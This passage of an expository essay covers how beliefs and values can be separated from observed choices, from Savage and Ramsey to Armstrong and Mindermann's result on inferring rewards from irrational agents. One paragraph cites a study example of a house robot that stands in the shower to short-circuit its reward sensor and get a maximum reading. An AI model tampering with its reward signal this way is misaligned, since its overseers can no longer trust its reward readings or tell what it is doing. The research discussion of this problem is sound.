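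Savage's answer was to include the state in the description of each consequence, so that Mr. Smith receives "$50 and my wife has survived" or "$50 and my wife has died" rather than just $50. Each of these can then have a fixed worth. Baccelli objects that the theorem then requires Mr. Smith to have preferences over impossible acts, including one that yields "$50 and my wife has survived" in states where she dies. He also objects that the move makes everyone's utility state-independent by construction, even though insurance economists have good reason to assume that the worth of money to a person can depend on their health. Savage granted that the problem was serious but wrote that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along", as Tsakas quotes him.

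### Which prize stays constant?

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed in 1990 that even what it means for a prize to be worth the same in every state depends on how the analyst describes the prizes. Baccelli's 2019 version of their two-currency example needs only two states. Suppose a dollar buys one euro in state A and half a euro in state B. A woman values money in proportion to its amount and can change currency freely. She is indifferent between receiving $100 if A obtains and receiving $100 if B obtains. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, she must think A and B equally likely.

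But 100 dollars is worth 100 euros in state A and 50 euros in state B, so she is also indifferent between receiving 100 euros in A and 50 euros in B. If a euro is worth the same to her in both states, then $100\,\pi(A) = 50\,\pi(B)$, which gives A a probability of one third and B two thirds. Her preferences among dollar acts and her preferences among euro acts both obey Savage's axioms, so the theorem yields a unique probability for each set of acts, but the two probabilities differ.

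An analyst could sensibly reply that the prize to hold constant is whatever buys the same goods in both states, not a fixed amount of either currency. But this assumes something about what she wants money for, and the analyst has to add that assumption to the evidence from her bets.

Baccelli argues that choices can reveal more about people who depart from expected utility. Suppose someone distrusts their own probability estimates and so gives extra weight to whichever outcome is worse. Their willingness to trade money in one state for money in the other changes abruptly where the two outcomes are equally good. For someone with state-independent utility, this happens when the two amounts are equal. For a downhearted husband, it happens when the amount he would get if his wife died is twice the amount he would get if she lived, so his choices reveal how he compares money across the two states.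 However, Tsakas notes that other models outside expected utility have the same identification problem.

### Ramsey's neutral proposition

Ramsey looked for a starting point from which to measure belief and desire in turn. He used what he called an ethically neutral proposition, one whose truth makes no difference in itself to how good the world is for the person. The usual example is that a coin lands heads. Suppose someone prefers a holiday to a day of work, and is indifferent between "a holiday if heads, work if tails" and "work if heads, a holiday if tails". Then they must give heads a probability of one half, since otherwise they would prefer the bet that gives the holiday on the likelier side.

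The analyst can now use the coin to measure desires, scoring the holiday at 100 and the day of work at 0. If the person finds a concert exactly as good as the coin gamble between them, the concert scores 50, and anything exactly as good as a coin gamble between the concert and the holiday scores 75. With enough scores, the analyst can measure other beliefs. If the person finds "a holiday if it rains, work if it doesn't" exactly as good as a guaranteed outcome that scores 70, they give rain a probability of 70%.

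The first step already assumes what the analyst would like to learn. Someone who gives heads a probability of one third, but for whom any prize is worth twice as much after heads, is also indifferent between the two gambles:

$$\tfrac13 \cdot 2u(x) + \tfrac23\,u(y) = \tfrac13 \cdot 2u(y) + \tfrac23\,u(x).$$

Baccelli notes that some later writers define a neutral event by this indifference alone, which makes the definition purely behavioral but leaves the probability undetermined. Ramsey's own definition requires that the person not care which way the event turns out. This is meant to rule out the odd gambler, but it is an assumption about wants. The assumption is very plausible for a coin, and the device is useful because it makes the assumption in a case few people would dispute.

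The same difficulty arises with rain, since a holiday in the rain is worth less than a holiday in the sun. An analyst could include the weather in the outcomes, as Savage included the wife's survival in his. But to score these outcomes with the coin, the analyst would have to offer a gamble that gives a rainy holiday on heads and a sunny one on tails, and the subject would have to believe that the analyst could control the weather. Ramsey recognized this requirement and imagined an experimenter whom the subject believes to have the power of the Almighty.

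### Where uniqueness fails inside the theory

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) avoids impossible acts altogether. Jeffrey drops the division into acts, states and consequences and treats all three as propositions. The person ranks propositions by how much they would welcome the news that each is true, and the number that measures this is the proposition's desirability, $V$. A proposition that can come true in several ways has the average desirability of those ways, weighted by their probabilities, as Schwarz explains in *A note on the scaling of desirability*. For incompatible $A$ and $B$,

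$$V(A \text{ or } B) = \frac{P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)}{P(A)+P(B)}.$$

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved that suitable preferences have a representation of this form. *The Logic of Decision* (Bolker 1998), a talk in Jeffrey's honor, distinguishes a "classic" case, in which the probability is unique, from one in which uniqueness is "weird". The weird case arises even if the analyst never lets utility vary unconventionally.

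The reason is easiest to see from a construction by Scott Garrabrant, which Demski presents in *Probability is real and value is complex*. For each proposition $X$, let $Q(X) = P(X)V(X)$. Both $P$ and $Q$ simply add up when incompatible propositions are joined, and the ranking depends only on the ratio $Q/P$. Mixtures of the two also add up, so replace $P$ by $dP + cQ$ and $Q$ by $bP + aQ$. In terms of probability and desirability, this gives

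$$P'(X) = P(X)\,\bigl(c\,V(X) + d\bigr), \qquad V'(X) = \frac{a\,V(X) + b}{c\,V(X) + d}.$$

The new pair represents the same preferences if three conditions hold:

- $ad - bc > 0$, so that $V'$ rises whenever $V$ does and the ranking stays the same;
- $c\,V(X) + d > 0$ for every $X$ with positive probability, so that no probability becomes zero or negative;
- $c\,V(T) + d = 1$, where $T$ is the proposition that is true whatever happens, so that the probabilities still sum to 1.

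Ana and Ben have submitted a joint paper to a journal, which will accept it, ask for revisions or reject it. Ana gives these outcomes probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%, and desirabilities of 3, 0 and −2. Setting $a = 1$, $b = 0$, $c = 0.2$ and $d = 1$ converts her numbers into Ben's.

| News | Ana's probability | Ana's desirability | Ben's probability | Ben's desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 20% | 3 | 32% | 1.88 |
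| Accepted or revisions | 70% | 0.86 | 82% | 0.73 |
| Revisions | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Accepted or rejected | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Revisions or rejected | 80% | −0.75 | 68% | −0.88 |
| Rejected | 30% | −2 | 18% | −3.33 |

Ana and Ben rank every piece of news the same way, but Ana thinks rejection is more likely than acceptance and Ben thinks the opposite. Ben also values acceptance less than Ana does and minds rejection more. If they care only about acceptance, revisions and rejection, the same preferences also fit someone who gives acceptance any probability strictly between 0 and 50%, with rejection making up the rest of that 50%. The probability of revisions stays at 50% because that news is as desirable as no news.

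More generally, the transformation multiplies the probabilities of equally desirable propositions by the same factor. Preferences therefore fix how likely such propositions are relative to each other, but not how likely good news is relative to bad news. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, show that whenever the preferences allow two different probability functions, those functions rank at least one pair of propositions differently by likelihood. This is because, on the infinite domain that Bolker's theorem needs, two probability functions that order all propositions alike must be identical.

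New information doesn't make Ana's and Ben's rankings differ either. After learning that $E$ is true, each ranks a proposition $X$ by the desirability of "$X$ and $E$", and they already ranked those conjunctions the same way.

The transformation can produce strange beliefs about one's own actions, which this theory treats as propositions like any other. In Demski's example, a traveler must go left or right without knowing which of two equally likely worlds they are in. In one world, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In the other, the right path leads to a pleasant village (+0.5) and the left path to a swamp (−0.5). The traveler goes left, which has a desirability of 0.25, against −0.25 for going right. If each combination of path and world has a probability of 25%, applying the transformation with $c = -0.5$, $a = d = 1$ and $b = 0$ gives a new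 traveler who still prefers left, by 0.29 to −0.22, but thinks that going left makes it 71% likely that they are in the world with the swamp. An analyst can rule out this traveler by assuming that people don't treat their choice of path as evidence about which world they are in. That assumption is reasonable, but it concerns beliefs, so the analyst can't get it from the preferences. Savage's framework builds in a similar separation between acts and states.

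Uniqueness returns if desirability has neither an upper nor a lower limit, because then any $c$ other than zero would make some probability negative. This is a strong assumption, since Savage's axioms imply that utility is bounded. A comment on *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* also mentions a second remedy, which is to treat judgments of comparative probability as basic data. The analyst then asks Ana and Ben whether acceptance or rejection is more likely.

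### Is there a fact about which pair is right?

One may doubt that anything real separates Ana from Ben if they would make the same choices in every situation. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought some indeterminacy of this kind was unavoidable. We explain an action by the agent's reasons when we find a desire and a belief that together make sense of it, and different pairs make equally good sense of the same actions. Mongin (2011), in *La théorie de la décision et la psychologie du sens commun*, sets out this view and explains why Davidson didn't think questionnaires would help. An analyst who uses a person's answers must also work out what the person means by them, so the answers add unknowns as well as evidence. Davidson credited decision theory with handling strengths of desire and degrees of belief, which everyday explanation handles badly, but he held that it only narrows the indeterminacy.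 Mongin partly disagrees, arguing that the theory has concepts of its own that overcome some of the limits of common sense.

Davidson chose among interpretations using the principle of charity, under which an interpreter makes the other person mostly right and mostly consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He compared the freedom that remains to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The comparison fits the zero and unit of utility well, but it fits Ana and Ben less well because which of two rooms is warmer never depends on the temperature scale.

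David Lewis also relied on charity, but of a more demanding kind. He regarded decision theory as a systematic account of "certain platitudes about belief, desire, preference and choice" (quoted by Mongin). For Lewis, a correct interpretation should fit the person's behavior, but it should also, as far as possible, attribute to them beliefs that their evidence supports and the sorts of desires that people have. His example was someone who wants a long life unless they were born on a Monday, in which case they want to live for an even number of weeks. This desire could fit the behavior of anyone born on a Tuesday, but Lewis thought an interpreter should still reject it.

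For an analyst, charity is one more identifying assumption. It would often settle the case of Ana and Ben, but it tends to misdescribe people whose beliefs are unreasonable. If the journal accepts one paper in five and both of them know it, a charitable interpreter gives both of them Ana's probabilities. But Ben may be an optimist, in which case the interpreter predicts all his choices and still describes him wrongly. On Lewis's view, the interpreter could correct the mistake only by finding something else about Ben, such as a history of disappointed hopes, that makes optimism the better interpretation overall.

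Lyle Zynda's argument, published in 2000, goes further, because it changes the rule for combining beliefs and desires as well as the beliefs. Take any expected-utility maximizer with probabilities $p$, and define a new measure of belief $b = 9p + 1$, which runs from 1 for the impossible to 10 for the certain. These are not probabilities on any scale that starts at zero. If rain has a probability of 0.4, then $b$ is 4.6 for rain and 6.4 for no rain, which adds up to 11 although certainty is only 10. Now suppose the person ranks acts by

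$$\sum_s b(s)\,u(f(s)) - \sum_s u(f(s)).$$

The new rule always gives nine times the expected utility, so the person makes exactly the same choices. For example, leaving the umbrella at home, which loses 10 if it rains, has an expected utility of −4, and the new rule gives $-46 + 10 = -36$. Zynda concluded that a representation theorem can show only that people act as if they have probabilistic beliefs, not that they have them.

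Because $b$ is $p$ in different units and orders events by likelihood in the same way, this example is weaker than Ana and Ben's as a case of two people who believe different things. It still counts against inferring probabilities from behavior, because what counts as a mere change of units depends on the rule the person actually uses, and the choices don't show which rule that is. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue more broadly that representation theorems can neither establish what degrees of belief are nor justify requiring them to be probabilities.

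Realists hold that a person has particular beliefs whether or not choices reveal them, partly because beliefs do more than guide bets. Baccelli describes an expert on a foreign country's politics who thinks that a certain candidate will win the election. She also thinks his victory would be so disastrous that money would mean nothing to her afterwards, so she won't bet on him at any odds. A representation that gives the candidate no chance predicts her bets but is useless to someone who wants her forecast. Tsakas makes a similar reply to theorists who regard the identification problem as harmless because every representation predicts the same choices. An investor who consults a property expert wants to know what the expert believes about house prices and doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house.

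If preferences are more than choices, the analyst may have evidence beyond choices. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists regard a preference as a judgment that explains choices. Mr. Smith can make such judgments about options that nobody could offer him. In Edi Karni and David Schmeidler's method, as Baccelli explains it, he ranks hypothetical lotteries, such as a 30% chance of having $50 with his wife alive and a 70% chance of having $100 with his wife dead. Because the lottery states the probabilities, his answers don't depend on his own beliefs about her survival, and they reveal what money is worth to him in each state. The analyst can then divide this out of his ordinary bets to get his probability that she will survive.

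The method recovers the true 50% for the downhearted husband. It also works for the cautious and ascetic husbands, whose bets had implied no probability. For the devastated husband, it shows only that he refuses to bet on his wife's death because he is indifferent to money, not because he is certain she will live. In *On the determination of subjective probability by choices*, Karni and Mongin (2000) prefer the probabilities found this way even when a state-independent utility fits the person's bets and implies different ones. But no experimenter can let Mr. Smith choose between a 30% and a 60% chance that his wife survives, so the analyst has to take his word for which he would prefer. A record of behavior contains no such stated preferences, so an analyst who has only the record can be a realist about Mr. Smith's beliefs but cannot find out what they are.

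## The no-free-lunch result for values and rationality, and how it relates

The demonstrators so far (the umbrella carriers, the ferry commuter and Mr. Smith) may have had the wrong probabilities, but each chose what looked best given those probabilities, sometimes with random noise. People also make other kinds of mistakes, such as putting off work they care about, and an analyst who assumes they choose sensibly will take those mistakes for what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an analyst can learn from behavior without knowing either the demonstrator's reward or how well the demonstrator pursues it. They prove in one line that behavior alone reveals nothing about the reward. They also argue, partly by theorem and partly by conjecture, that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the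 problem.

### Any reward fits any behavior

A planner is a function $p$ that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It represents how the demonstrator turns rewards into behavior, including the effects of foresight, forgetfulness and bias. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the analyst knows the demonstrator's complete policy $\pi$ and how the environment works, so further observation adds no information. A planner and a reward $R$ are compatible with the behavior if $p(R) = \pi$.

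For every policy and every reward, some planner connects the two. To prove it, let $p$ return $\pi$ whatever reward it receives.

Suppose a woman eats cake every evening. She may love cake and plan well, or she may care more about her health and have little self-control. The theorem also allows that she wants above all to see Peru, but has a planner that makes her eat cake regardless of what she wants.

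Observing the demonstrator in more environments doesn't identify her reward if her planner is unknown. Her behavior across all the environments can be treated as one longer policy, and a planner that ignores the reward can produce that policy too. If she is known to be an exact optimizer, observing her in enough different environments can remove much of the ambiguity about her reward.

Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as an instance of David Hume's point that statements about what is don't imply statements about what ought to be. They also put it in terms of probability. To find out how likely the behavior is under a given reward, the analyst has to average over planners:

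$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p).$$

The weights $P(p)$ describe how plausible each planner is before any behavior is observed, and behavior doesn't determine them. Later work accepts this conclusion, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites it as the reason methods that use only behavior must make strong assumptions about how rewards lead to actions.

### What the ignorance can cost

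Suppose a machine has to act on the demonstrator's behalf without knowing the reward. Its regret is the difference between the reward it could have collected and the reward it did collect. Armstrong and Mindermann take their bound on this regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies machines with unreliable reward sensors. In one of its examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then shows the maximum reading. The robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one in the shower or the one for baking cakes. If every kind of corruption is possible, the robot's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any behavior could incur, whatever the robot does.

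The proof pairs each reward $R$ with its negative, $-R$. Let $M$ be the most that any policy can collect under $R$, let $m$ be the least, and let $V$ be what the machine collects. Its regret under $R$ is $M - V$. Under $-R$ every total changes sign, so the best possible total is $-m$, the machine collects $-V$, and its regret is $V - m$. The two regrets add up to $M - m$, so at least one is at least $(M - m)/2$. If $R$ is the reward with the widest gap between $M$ and $m$, that gap is also the largest possible regret under any reward.

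The machine can't solve this problem by learning as it goes. Everitt and colleagues show that for every true reward and corruption, there is a reversed reward with a matching corruption that gives exactly the same readings. The machine therefore acts the same way in both worlds. In Armstrong and Mindermann's result, the demonstrator's behavior takes the place of these readings, and an unknown planner can distort it in any way.

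The worst-case loss is at least half of the attainable value, and often more. With two options, tossing a coin keeps it to one half. With ten options, of which one unknown option is worth 1 and the others nothing, any rule gives some option a chance of 10% or less, so the worst-case loss is at least 90%. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), proves that the worst-case loss still reaches half of the attainable value when the set of possible rewards is sufficiently rich, even if it doesn't include every function.

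All of this concerns the worst case. A machine could ignore the reversed reward if it had good reason to assign it a probability a million times lower than the original's. The theorem shows that behavior can't provide that reason, so it has to come from a prior judgment about which explanations are plausible. Simplicity is the natural basis for that judgment, because people usually get around no-free-lunch theorems in other kinds of inference by favoring simpler explanations.

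### Explanations that are too simple

Kolmogorov complexity measures how simple something is by the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that produces it. A simplicity prior favors explanations with short programs, typically halving the weight of an explanation for each extra bit. Armstrong and Mindermann apply this measure to planner and reward together, and construct three "degenerate" pairs that fit any policy:

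- **An indifferent planner with a reward of zero.** The demonstrator wants nothing and carries out $\pi$ regardless.
- **A greedy planner with the reward $R_\pi$,** which is 1 for doing what $\pi$ does and 0 for anything else. The demonstrator is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
- **An anti-greedy planner with the reward $-R_\pi$.** The demonstrator always picks the action they like least.

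The woman with the cake may be eating by reflex, she may want exactly this cake at exactly this hour, or she may hate it and get every decision wrong.

They also show how to reverse any explanation. For a planner $p$, define $-p$ as the planner that treats each reward as $p$ would treat its negative, so $-p(R) = p(-R)$. Then $-p(-R) = p(R) = \pi$, so the pair $(-p, -R)$ fits whenever $(p, R)$ does. Reversing a believable account of someone's life gives a person who wants to be ill, poor and lonely but consistently fails to achieve this.

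None of these pairs is much more complex than the simplest pair that fits. Given the shortest program for any compatible pair, running its planner on its reward produces $\pi$, and a few more lines turn $\pi$ into any of the three degenerate pairs. If the shortest explanation of a person's behavior takes a billion bits and the extra lines take a hundred, no degenerate pair needs more than a billion and one hundred bits. Reversing a pair adds even less, only two minus signs.

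The length of the extra lines depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which a single character stands for the explanation we consider right and every other explanation takes an enormous program. So Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which the few operations they use are short. Deciding what counts as reasonable takes judgment, but the requirement is mild. In an ordinary language, for instance, the greedy planner needs little more than a loop that compares actions and keeps the best.

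Other measures of simplicity don't remove the problem. Penalizing running time as well doesn't help, because the indifferent planner is as fast as the policy itself. The greedy planner looks slower, since it has to run the policy once for every available action to find the one with a reward of 1, but if it can read the reward's program, it can find the policy inside and run it only once. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward fails because every degenerate pair has one trivial half. Requiring both halves to be about equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but it still allows a demonstrator who acts by reflex in half of all situations and, in the other half, wants to do exactly what they do.

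An explanation whose length is within a constant of the minimum can still be much less probable than the shortest one under a simplicity prior, a point Armstrong and Mindermann don't discuss. If each extra bit halves an explanation's weight, and the believable explanation were the shortest and its reverse ten bits longer, the prior would favor the believable one by about a thousand to one. Observing more behavior wouldn't change those odds, because both explanations predict the same behavior. The theorem limits how strongly simplicity can favor either explanation, but it doesn't establish which is shorter.

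### Is the right explanation also the simplest?

A strict simplicity prior would mislead the analyst badly if the right explanation were much longer than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is, but they call their arguments mostly qualitative. They can't prove it because they have no formal definition of the right explanation. They call a pair "reasonable" if it agrees with human judgments about what is rational, and note that a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem.

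The first argument is that a reasonable pair contains a great deal of detail. In experiments on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A reasonable planner has to include the size of this effect and account for why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The second argument is that much of this detail isn't in the behavior. American and Indian observers explain the same actions differently, and people disagree about the rational answer to some well-known puzzles and sometimes change their own answers. Picking one reasonable pair therefore requires information about who is judging. Lastly, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to derive people's values from their conduct and haven't found one.

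The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo replied that these results don't establish the intended conclusion. Human behavior is very complex, so a reasonable pair may also be very complex and still be the shortest way to produce it. Armstrong and Mindermann's proofs don't rule this out. They build the degenerate pairs out of the policy, and if the shortest program for the policy works by applying a reasonable planner to a reasonable reward, then each degenerate pair contains that planner and reward, plus some extra code. In that case, a search that starts with the shortest programs would reach the reasonable pair first.

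Kokotajlo added that the same reasoning would also rule out using simplicity to find the laws of physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. One degenerate explanation starts with an empty universe and has a law that lists everything that will ever happen. Another puts the whole list into the initial conditions and has laws that do nothing. Both are only slightly more complex than the simplest explanation. The true laws are complicated too, and physicists haven't finished finding them, but few people conclude that simplicity is no guide to the laws of nature.

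One answer is that being wrong in this way does physicists no harm. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a later note by Armstrong, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions. No data could distinguish the two, but this doesn't matter because either can be used to make predictions. The choice between two rewards that predict the same behavior does matter if someone intends to act on one of them, since a helper who pursues $-R$ does the opposite of one who pursues $R$. This answer is right about the reversed pair but only partly right about the degenerate ones. Physicists also want to know what would have happened under other conditions, which they can't learn from a law that merely lists actual events, so they too need the right division, and they seem to find it.

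Armstrong's main answer, in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, is that a person's biases and preferences together contain more information than the person's behavior does. From a reasonable pair, one can calculate how far each action falls short of the best one, and this shortfall varies between situations in complicated ways. With a degenerate pair, the shortfall is the same in every situation. So a program for a degenerate pair only has to produce the behavior, while a program for a reasonable pair has to be long enough to produce the shortfalls too.

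How much length the shortfalls add depends on the point in dispute, which is whether the shortest program for the behavior already contains a reasonable planner and reward. They add almost nothing if it does, but may add a lot if it doesn't. Armstrong accepts that a simple route from behavior to biases could exist, but takes the fact that nobody has found one as evidence against it. That evidence is weak. Nobody has the shortest program for a human being's behavior, and no general method could find it, because Kolmogorov complexity isn't computable. We therefore can't infer much about what such a program would contain from the failure of a few thousand years of philosophy.

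There is little evidence for Kokotajlo's possibility either, and he suspected that simplicity is not enough. A mature theory of the brain may have many parts, none of which is obviously the planner or the reward, and people would then have to argue about which parts a helper should respect and which it should correct. But he described a case in which simplicity seems to work. Someone gives little to charity, mostly in public, to causes that do little good. They may care about the poor but have many biases, or they may want to look as if they care. Many people would prefer the second explanation, partly because it is shorter.

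The conjecture remains open, though later discussion sometimes confuses it with the theorems. Another note, *toy model of preference bias and extra information*, says the original paper showed that full rationality is always a simpler explanation than a mixture of biases and preferences. The theorems establish only that full rationality is nearly as simple as the simplest explanation. The toy model does show how little information may be missing. When six explanations remain for how much a person offers for chocolate after hearing a random number, picking the right one takes $\log_2 6$, or about 2.6, bits. Choosing between a reward and its reverse takes one bit, but no amount of behavior supplies the missing information in either case.

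### Beliefs as part of the planner

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which opposite rewards explain the same action without any irrationality. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which beats anything he could have except an unlikely pair of tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls. She may want the money and expect to win because the odds favor her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win a large pot, and have concluded from his confidence that he holds the tens. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but calling is rational under each, given the corresponding estimate of Bob's cards.

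The umbrella carriers were ambiguous in the same way, and the case can be written in the language of planners. After a signal $o$, a demonstrator who maximizes expected reward chooses

$$p(R)(o) = \arg\max_a \sum_s b(s \mid o)\,R(s,a),$$

where $b(s \mid o)$ is the belief they form from their prior and from what they take the signal to mean. Everything in this formula apart from $R$ belongs to the planner. An observation model and a prior, followed by maximization, are therefore one planner among many, and an analyst who doesn't know the demonstrator's information doesn't know which planner in this family to use. Armstrong and Mindermann mention in a footnote that their setting covers partial observation.

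It would be a mistake to infer that their theorem already proves the ambiguity between rewards and information. The planner in their proof ignores the reward, and no maximizer does that, whatever they believe. When an analyst rules out some planners, the ambiguity may shrink or disappear, so each narrower family needs its own argument. The comparison that follows is an inference from the definitions and not a published result. It uses four families, each of which contains the next:

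1. any planner at all;
2. a maximizer with any signals and any beliefs;
3. a maximizer with any signals, but with correct beliefs given those signals;
4. a maximizer who sees the state.

Reversing the reward is a good test of these families, because an analyst who can't tell whether someone wants a thing or its opposite has learned very little, and because the regret bound depends only on whether the reward can be reversed. If any planner is allowed, the reversed reward always fits the behavior, since $-p$ is also a planner.

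It often also works for maximizers with arbitrary beliefs. Suppose penalty kicks go left or right equally often, and the kicker's hips point toward the side of the shot 80% of the time. A goalkeeper dives the way the hips point on 95% of kicks, and always saves the shot when he dives to the correct side. If a save is worth 5 to him and he reads the hips correctly, diving with them is worth $0.8 \times 5 = 4$ and diving against them is worth $0.2 \times 5 = 1$. Under softmax choice with a precision of 1, the difference of 3 means he dives with the hips about 95% of the time.

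Now suppose someone has bribed the keeper, so a save is worth −5 to him, and he mistakenly believes the kicker's hips point away from the shot 80% of the time. He expects to save 20% of kicks by diving with the hips and 80% by diving against them, so the two dives are worth −1 and −4 to him. The difference is again 3, and he too dives with the hips 95% of the time. He wants the opposite of what the honest keeper wants, but the two behave identically at every precision whenever the bribe makes a save as bad for him as it is good for the honest keeper.

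The keeper's situation is symmetrical, but the construction doesn't need symmetry. Consider a single decision with a reward $R$ that depends on the outcome, ranging from $m$ for the worst outcome to $M$ for the best. A demonstrator expects action $a$ to bring a reward of $E(a)$. Give a second demonstrator the reward $-R$, and let them believe that each action leads to the best or the worst outcome, with probabilities such that the expected value of $R$ is $M + m - E(a)$. Such probabilities always exist because this number lies between $m$ and $M$. To the second demonstrator the action is worth

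$$-\bigl(M + m - E(a)\bigr) = E(a) - (M+m),$$

which differs from its worth to the first demonstrator by the same amount for every action. So the two choose alike, with or without noise.

This requires complete freedom over what the demonstrator believes their actions will lead to. If the analyst fixes some of those beliefs, reversal can fail. For example, if the umbrella costs 12 to carry and a soaking costs 10, its owner always leaves it at home. With the signs reversed, carrying it is worth 12, a soaking is worth 10 and staying dry without it is worth nothing, so leaving it at home is worse whether or not it rains. No belief about the weather could then explain the owner's choice. Wald and Pearce's result on dominated actions applies here, and *Equivalence between best responses and undominated* extends it to arbitrary compact sets of options, including continuous ranges such as how much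 insurance to buy.

The umbrella example also shows how misreading the world differs from having Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner. Someone with the planner $-p$ always does what serves them worst, so if they liked money they would take 5 dollars over 10. The bribed keeper would take the 10, because his error affects only choices that depend on which way the ball is going.

Armstrong has argued that a person who competently pursues good outcomes is physically no different from one who is perfectly incompetent at pursuing bad ones. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, he concludes that a person's preferences are an interpretation that observers choose to adopt, not a fact about the person. This is easier to accept for the reversed planner than for the two keepers. An ordinary observer would say that one of the keepers took a bribe and is wrong about hips, and could imagine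 finding out whether this was true.

If we assume that the keeper's beliefs are correct, we can rule out that he was bribed. The bribed keeper saves most of the shots he wants to let in only because he misreads the kicker's hips, and if he knew what they meant, he would dive the other way. The next section proves more generally that correct beliefs rule out the reversed reward when the demonstrator's behavior tracks the state. That condition is needed because a keeper who can't read the kicker and always dives left would be right half of the time diving either way, so he may want to save the ball or to miss it.

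| What the analyst assumes | Reward for doing whatever they did | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Any planner | fits | fits |
| Maximizer, any beliefs | fits | fits if beliefs about what actions lead to are unrestricted |
| Maximizer, correct beliefs | fits | excluded if behavior tracks the state |
| Maximizer, sees the state | fits | excluded unless the demonstrator is indifferent |

The middle column never changes. The reward $R_\pi$ describes someone who is fully rational and fully informed, so no assumption about beliefs can exclude it. The analyst therefore has to restrict the reward as well. Otherwise, the analyst can't learn from behavior that the narrowest family is too narrow.

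In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2021), Ashesh Rambachan finds the same pattern among New York judges, who decide whether to release defendants before trial partly by predicting whether they will fail to appear. If a judge's utility may depend on every recorded characteristic of the defendant, any pattern of releases is consistent with accurate beliefs, because the judge may simply care about those characteristics. The same is true if nothing limits how often the detained defendants would have failed to appear. Rambachan therefore assumes that certain characteristics affect only the judge's predictions, and uses the near-random assignment of cases to limit how often detained defendants would have failed to appear. Under these assumptions, he estimates that at least 20% of the judges make systematic prediction mistakes. He rejects only the combination of accurate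 beliefs and his restriction on utility, so a judge who does care about the excluded characteristics could fail the test without making any mistake.

Economists who study discrimination also try to separate preferences from beliefs. They usually explain unequal treatment either by dislike of a group or by accurate beliefs about its average member. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, point out that employers and others may also hold false beliefs about groups, and that this possibility creates an identification problem when trying to separate the two explanations. For example, an employer who rarely hires from a group may dislike its members or underestimate them.

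Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes one planner in advance. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, characterize the ambiguity that remains under each of the most common choices. They also consider it practically impossible for a simple model to fully capture the real relationship between human preferences and behavior, so every such choice is wrong to some degree.

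The regret bound applies whenever reversal can't be ruled out, because its proof requires only that both $R$ and $-R$ are possible. Suppose a device knows where the ball is going and can move the keeper there. If it takes him to the ball with probability $q$, its regret is $5(1-q)$ if he is honest and $5q$ if he isn't. The larger of these is at least 2.5, half of what is at stake, and more footage of him diving won't reduce that minimum.

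### Does simplicity rule out false beliefs?

Once an analyst assumes that the demonstrator is a maximizer, simplicity works better for identifying beliefs than it did for identifying planners. Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider this case, but their method carries over to it. The analyst already has a description of the environment, so specifying correct beliefs takes only a short instruction to copy the true probabilities. False beliefs take more bits. If the keeper thinks that the hips are right 73% of the time, the analyst has to specify that number, which takes about 7 bits if any whole percentage is possible. With dozens of independent errors, the description soon becomes so long that a preference for simplicity would rule it out. In the general problem, the analyst has no true planner to copy, so simplicity doesn't help in this way.

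Unfortunately, it works least well against reversal. Believing the exact opposite of the truth also has a short description, because the analyst can copy the true probabilities and swap left and right. This holds in complicated environments too. The recipe given above, in which each action leads to the best or the worst outcome, calculates the false beliefs from the true ones and the reward, so its length doesn't grow with the number of actions or outcomes. For a single decision, then, the description length of a reversed reward with the matching beliefs is within a constant of the original explanation's, just as it was for $(-p,-R)$.

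Simplicity also ranks errors in a strange order. It makes a keeper who reads the hips exactly backwards more plausible than one who thinks they are right 73% of the time when the true figure is 80%. Most people would say the reverse, because they assume the keeper has learned from earlier penalties. That assumption doesn't follow from simplicity. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) build learning into the planner in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. Their demonstrators may act badly at first, but either their average regret vanishes over time or their behavior converges to softmax choice. The paper proves guarantees for some methods of inferring the reward, and proves that in other cases no guarantee is possible.

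Even an analyst who is sure that the demonstrator's beliefs are correct still has to decide what the demonstrator knew, and favoring the simplest explanation can be misleading. When the record omits the harbor flag, the ferry commuter looks just like someone who sees the truth and has weaker preferences. That explanation takes two numbers, one preference for each state. The true explanation needs two preferences plus the flag's reliability in each state. Seeing everything is about the simplest information a person can have, so a simplicity prior will tend to favor it whenever the analyst can adjust the rewards to fit.

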